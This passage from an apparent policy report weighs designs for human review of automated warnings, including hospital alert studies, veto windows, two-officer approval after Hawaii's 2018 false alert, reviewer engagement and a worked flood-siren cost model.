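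### Later hospital evaluations

Evaluations of other hospital alerts have had mixed results. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) compared patients just above an alert threshold with those just below it. These groups should be closely similar, so the design gives stronger evidence that the alert caused any difference between them. According to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, the alert led to fewer escalations of care among patients near the threshold. The same review describes another hospital study in which deaths fell after an AI tool was introduced, but the comparison with a control group was too imprecise to rule out the possibility that the tool had no effect.

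In *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence*, four of the six studies that reported hospital deaths found fewer deaths, but only one reduction was statistically significant. An older Cochrane review, cited in *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, found no consistent benefit to patients from combining early warning scores with response teams.

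Human screening reduces the number of alerts that staff receive. In *Scaling Wireless Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Across an 8-Hospital Health System*, technicians at a central desk dismissed about half of the alerts. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, emergency department nurses passed on about 55 per cent of alerts to doctors, and deaths fell.

But deaths have also fallen where no one screened the alerts first. In *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017) studied two ward areas in a British hospital where the system sent abnormal readings straight to the response team. Deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients (8.1 per cent) to 147 among 2,263 (6.5 per cent). This was a simple before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the hospital might explain the fall. Even so, the result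 means the lower death rate at Kaiser is better evidence for acting on alerts than for having a person check them first.

### Approval compared with a veto

An approver can become a bottleneck. *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* reports that when software replanned the routes of several unmanned vehicles more often, the operator's workload rose and the system performed worse. Approvers can also miss problems while paying attention. In a simulator study, 30 pilots had to approve what their aircraft's automation proposed after instructions from air traffic control. They often missed conflicts between a proposal and the instruction or their own goals, especially when short of time.

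A veto window removes that bottleneck. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, tested one at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Each of 12 participants supervised four simulated armed drones for two half-hour sessions, one busier than the other. Three groups ordered every strike themselves, with different amounts of help from the display. In the fourth group, the software carried out each strike after a countdown of up to 30 seconds unless the participant stopped it. Messages sometimes removed a target from the list, and a participant who missed the message could destroy a friendly target.

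The veto group had the highest scores and the least waiting. In the busy session, it scored significantly better than only one of the other three groups, whose display also predicted periods of heavy work. That display seems to have lowered that group's scores, because participants spent too long rearranging their schedules to avoid the predicted rush.

With three people in each group, the experiment was too small to show whether a veto is safe. The research team warns in its summary that the veto group struck more wrong targets, but there were only eight wrong strikes across all groups, in about 60 opportunities, and the difference between groups was not statistically significant. The group with the least automation also appeared to make more of these errors than the two groups with intermediate levels of automation.

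Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan also did not test approval, in which software proposes an action and waits for a yes, because they thought it too similar to the veto. They cite an experiment by Ruff and colleagues in which approval worked better than the veto. An agency therefore can't use laboratory results to justify a veto window. The better argument for one is that an alert still goes out if the officer is asleep.

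A system can also try to reach another person before it acts. *A Community-in-the-Loop Approach to Smart Home Monitoring for Aging in Place* describes a prototype that emails people when their movements at home change. If they don't answer within an hour, it texts them, then contacts a friend or relative, and finally asks a health worker to phone.

A flood office would need to reach an officer in seconds. If each of three officers had a 70 per cent chance of answering, at least one would answer 97 per cent of the time. This assumes their absences are unrelated, which is least likely on a holiday weekend.

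### Two signatures and a correction ready to send

After the false missile alert of 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency began requiring two officers to validate every alert and test, and wrote a correction message in advance. The second officer is meant to catch mistakes by the first. This check would probably have prevented the 2018 alert, since two colleagues had recognised that it was a drill.

Requiring two signatures also makes a real alert more likely to be blocked. Suppose each officer stops 60 per cent of wrong alerts and 6 per cent of right ones, the rates in Yan's experiment on approving an AI assistant's actions. If either can refuse and they judge independently, together they stop 84 per cent of the wrong alerts but also about 12 per cent of the right ones. If the second officer just trusts the first, the pair are no better than one person and take longer. To keep their judgements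 separate, an agency could hide the first officer's answer until the second has decided.

Keeping two officers on duty at all hours would take 8.4 full-time posts. Requiring both to approve a warning therefore suits an alert like Hawaii's, which could terrify a whole state, better than a county's flood siren.

Preparing a correction in advance is a much easier choice because it takes an afternoon and delays no alert. It doesn't prevent the false alert, and its benefit depends on someone being authorised to send it immediately, without calling others for advice first.

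### Sending the sure ones and checking the doubtful ones

Many systems already grade alerts by the seriousness of the danger, as Android does with its quiet and loud earthquake alerts. *Effectiveness and Medicoeconomic Evaluation of Home Monitoring of Patients With Mild COVID-19* reports that a French service monitoring Covid patients at home graded its 285,496 alerts by priority, and about one in ten got the higher grade. Grading by confidence would instead separate alerts by how likely they are to be true.

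An agency could use those grades to decide which alerts a person sees. In the earlier worked example, a false alert cost 1 unit and a missed one 50, while the reviewer stopped 80 per cent of false detections and 5 per cent of real ones. If the review takes no time, the cheapest response to each detection is:

| Chance that the danger is real | Cheapest response |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.4 per cent | Send nothing |
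| From 0.4 to 24 per cent | Ask a person |
| Above 24 per cent | Send at once |

The reviewer is most useful in the middle band, where the detection is doubtful but the danger is too serious to ignore. Below it, even a good reviewer would approve enough false alerts to outweigh the rare real danger. Above it, the reviewer's occasional wrong refusal does more harm than the false alerts would. The band narrows if review takes time or costs money.

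This works only if the software's confidence grades are accurate. In Nevada in 2025, five stations reported the same non-existent earthquake, so a grade based only on the number of stations might have been high. To check the grades, an agency would have to compare past ones with what happened, and on a river that seldom floods it may take decades to collect enough cases.

### Sensors that fail separately

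The Texas siren guide recommends requiring two sensors to agree. This protects against a fault in one sensor only if the two fail for different reasons. Two gauges that share a battery, a radio link or a bridge pier where branches collect may fail together.

Requiring two gauges to agree also makes it easier to miss a real flood, because one dead gauge can keep the siren from sounding. Requiring any two of three gauges to agree avoids most of that problem, but a county has to buy and maintain the third gauge.

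Sometimes fixing the data takes less effort than screening out false alarms. *Incorporating a real-time automatic alerting system based on electronic medical records* reports on a Korean hospital whose system sent 7,523 alerts in about a year. The response team acted on only 14.8 per cent. Mistakes in recording patients' readings caused most of the false alarms, though their share fell from 79 to 59 per cent over the period. Deaths in the hospital didn't change. The agency should record the reason each time a reviewer refuses a warning, so that it can find and fix recurring errors.

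### What kept reviewers interested in their work

Even a well-designed oversight system needs people who keep paying attention after the first few weeks. Faas and colleagues conducted a three-month study of eight tutors reviewing an AI learning assistant. A researcher attended 12 weekly meetings, and the tutors filled in four questionnaires and took part in two workshops. After the first workshop, the team designed six changes to address the tutors' complaints and introduced them in the ninth week.

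| Change | What tutors could now do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Choose conversations to review, for instance by length | Among the most valued; it made the work less monotonous |
| Peer sharing | Show a conversation to the other tutors | Among the most valued; it created a sense of community |
| Feedback inbox | Read comments on their own reviews | Useful, but they wanted comments more often |
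| Save for later | Set a conversation aside | Little discussed; one tutor used it to seek advice |
| Student messaging | Write to the student concerned | Little discussed; some used it to correct specific mistakes |
| Updated assistant | See the assistant change after their reviews | It gave the work more purpose, but happened only once |

Seven of the eight tutors then rated their sense of mastery higher, and the eighth gave the same rating as before. All but one rated their sense of connection with other people the same or lower, although they had praised the sharing feature in the workshop. They may have become more aware of how little contact they had with students. With eight people, no comparison group and about three weeks of the new interface, these ratings are only suggestive.

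The tutors rarely saw any effect from their work, which Faas and colleagues regard as a fault in the oversight itself, and the new interface could not make up for it. A flood office could easily avoid this fault by telling the duty officer how the river level changed after each decision, because an officer who stops an alert can't learn from it without knowing how high the water rose.

Reviewers who pick the most interesting alerts may leave the dull ones unread and miss an error in them. An agency could let staff choose some of the alerts they review and assign the rest at random.

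The tutors also contradicted one another, and sometimes themselves. One noticed that they had marked something as a problem in one conversation and its opposite as a problem in another. Nobody had decided what the assistant should do. Faas and colleagues point out that no one can measure how well a reviewer detects errors without first defining what counts as an error.

### Triggers agreed in advance

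A written trigger fixes that standard for warnings. If officials, forecasters and residents agree in May that the siren sounds at three metres, the officer on duty in July only has to decide whether the reading is accurate. The officer doesn't have to judge whether three metres is bad enough or worry about taking the blame for a false alert.

Kaiser's service also relies on rules set in advance. Response nurses must act on an alert within three hours, and AHRQ reports that they follow the required steps more than 90 per cent of the time. ShakeAlert and Japan's volcano warnings also use criteria that officials set beforehand. Nobody compared agreed triggers with an official's discretion in these cases, so they don't show which saves more lives.

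A trigger can't account for facts its designers left out, such as a bridge closed for repairs or a festival on the riverbank. An agency can let the officer warn earlier than the rule requires but not later. This lets the officer use local knowledge without bringing back the hesitation, though it causes some extra false alerts.

### Practice by hand and planted mistakes

Short periods of manual work may keep people alert to a machine's faults. In a flight simulation by Parasuraman and colleagues, some participants took over monitoring the engines for ten minutes in the middle of the experiment. Afterwards, they detected significantly more automation failures than participants who had left the monitoring to the software throughout. No such experiment has tested practice that lasts for years, as a flood office's would need to.

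Past floods are good practice material because a mistake harms nobody. The office can replay the gauge readings and have the forecaster decide when to warn. The forecaster should decide before seeing the software's forecast. Mitchell and colleagues, in their paper on AI agents, cite evidence that people agree more readily with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own.

Planted cases test people during ordinary work. Airport security services use software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. A flood office could add a draft alert based on a simulated broken gauge to the forecaster's queue and record whether the forecaster approves it.

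Planting alerts has two dangers. First, a planted alert could reach the public. A veto window makes this more likely, because a false alert that the officer overlooks goes out by default, so the software has to stop planted alerts from going out whatever the officer does. Second, planting can make staff too suspicious. If an office plants one wrong alert a week on a system that makes one real mistake a year, its officers will learn to expect mistakes and may start stopping real alerts. Planting realistic correct alerts as well would show whether they were doing this.

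### A siren with a 90-second veto

One system can combine several of these designs. Suppose a campsite lies 30 minutes downstream from two river gauges. If the water passes the trigger level at both gauges, software calls the duty officer, waits 90 seconds, and then sounds the siren unless the officer has stopped it.

| What happens | What the siren does |
|---|---|
| A branch makes one gauge read high | It stays silent, because the other gauge disagrees |
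| A shared radio fault makes both gauges read high | It sounds falsely after 90 seconds, unless the officer checks the river camera and stops it |
| A real flood comes and the officer is asleep | It sounds after 90 seconds, leaving 28 and a half minutes |
| A real flood comes and the officer is awake | It does the same, unless the officer stops it by mistake |
| A real flood comes and one gauge is stuck low | It stays silent, whether or not the officer is awake |

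The design copes well with a sleeping officer and a single false reading. Its weak point is the gauge that is stuck low.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Over ten years the river floods ten times, and there are 3,640 quiet nights. Each gauge reads falsely high on one quiet night in 100 and misses one flood in 20, independently of the others. On one quiet night in 1,000, a shared fault makes every gauge read high. The officer answers 70 per cent of calls in time. On those calls, the officer stops 60 per cent of false alerts and 6 per cent of real ones, as in Yan's experiment. A false siren counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed flood as 50. The 90-second delay adds 2.5 units per flood because it takes up 5 per cent of the warning time.

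The next table compares the 90-second design with four others.

| Rule | False sirens in ten years | Floods without a siren | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gauge, siren at once | 40 | 0.50 | 65 |
| Two gauges must agree, siren at once | 4.0 | 0.98 | 53 |
| Two gauges must agree, then a 90-second veto | 2.3 | 1.35 | 92 |
| Two gauges agree: siren at once. They disagree: the officer decides within 90 seconds | 24 | 0.35 | 43 |
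| Any two of three gauges agree, siren at once | 4.7 | 0.07 | 8 |

Adding the veto to the two-gauge siren makes it worse. Once the gauges agree, most alerts are real, so the officer has few false alerts to block and many real ones to block or delay. Even if the delay did no harm, the total would still be 70. For the veto to do no net harm in that case, the officer could block at most about one real alert in 190.

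The same officer is useful when the gauges disagree, which happens on about 72 quiet nights and in about one flood every ten years. Without the officer, the siren would stay silent each time, so the officer can only add warnings. This lowers the total harm from 53 to 43, but it adds about 20 false sirens and requires a phone call about every seven weeks. A county that suspends its automatic siren after three false alarms in a year might not accept the additional false sirens.

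A third gauge does far more good than any use of the officer. These results depend on the assumptions, particularly that a missed flood causes heavy losses. With a single bad gauge on a river that floods once in ten years, the 90-second veto would be worthwhile. An agency should run the calculation with its own figures before deciding where to put a person.

### Three figures to record in drills

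To do that calculation, an agency needs figures that few warning offices are likely to have:

- **Share of wrong alerts stopped:** the number of wrong alerts that staff stop before people act on them, divided by the number of wrong alerts in the drill.
- **Share of right alerts wrongly stopped:** the number of right alerts that staff refuse or veto, divided by the number of right alerts in the drill.
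- **Time to stop or correct:** the time from when a wrong alert appears on the officer's screen until the software cancels it or, if it has gone out, until a correction reaches the people who got it.

The first two figures are useful only together, since an officer who stops every alert scores perfectly on the first. The third must include delivery, the step where Hawaii and Baltimore County failed. The agency should report both the typical time and the slowest times, and count an unanswered call as a failure to stop a wrong alert.

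*Artificial intelligence–enabled nursing surveillance for pediatric cancer immunotherapy* proposes similar measures for hospitals, including how fast staff respond overnight and how many alerts they never close. When Liu and colleagues graded studies of automated emergency response, they reserved their top grade for studies that reported safety figures, such as delays and rates of false and missed alarms.

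Small drills give very rough estimates of how often staff stop wrong and right alerts. Suppose an officer handles 20 wrong and 20 right alerts, and stops 16 of the wrong ones and one of the right ones. The measured rates are 80 and 5 per cent, as in the earlier worked example, but the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 94 per cent for wrong alerts and from almost zero to 25 per cent for right ones. If staff really stopped 25 per cent of right alerts, even an instant review would be worthwhile only when fewer than about 6 per cent of detections were real, instead of 24 per cent.

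Few counties could run enough drills on their own to narrow that range. To show that staff wrongly stop fewer than one correct alert in 200, evaluators would need to see them handle about 600 correct alerts without stopping any. But FEMA's monthly proficiency tests add up to over 19,000 a year. If one in twenty included a decision about a realistic draft alert, FEMA would have more than 900 results in the first year.
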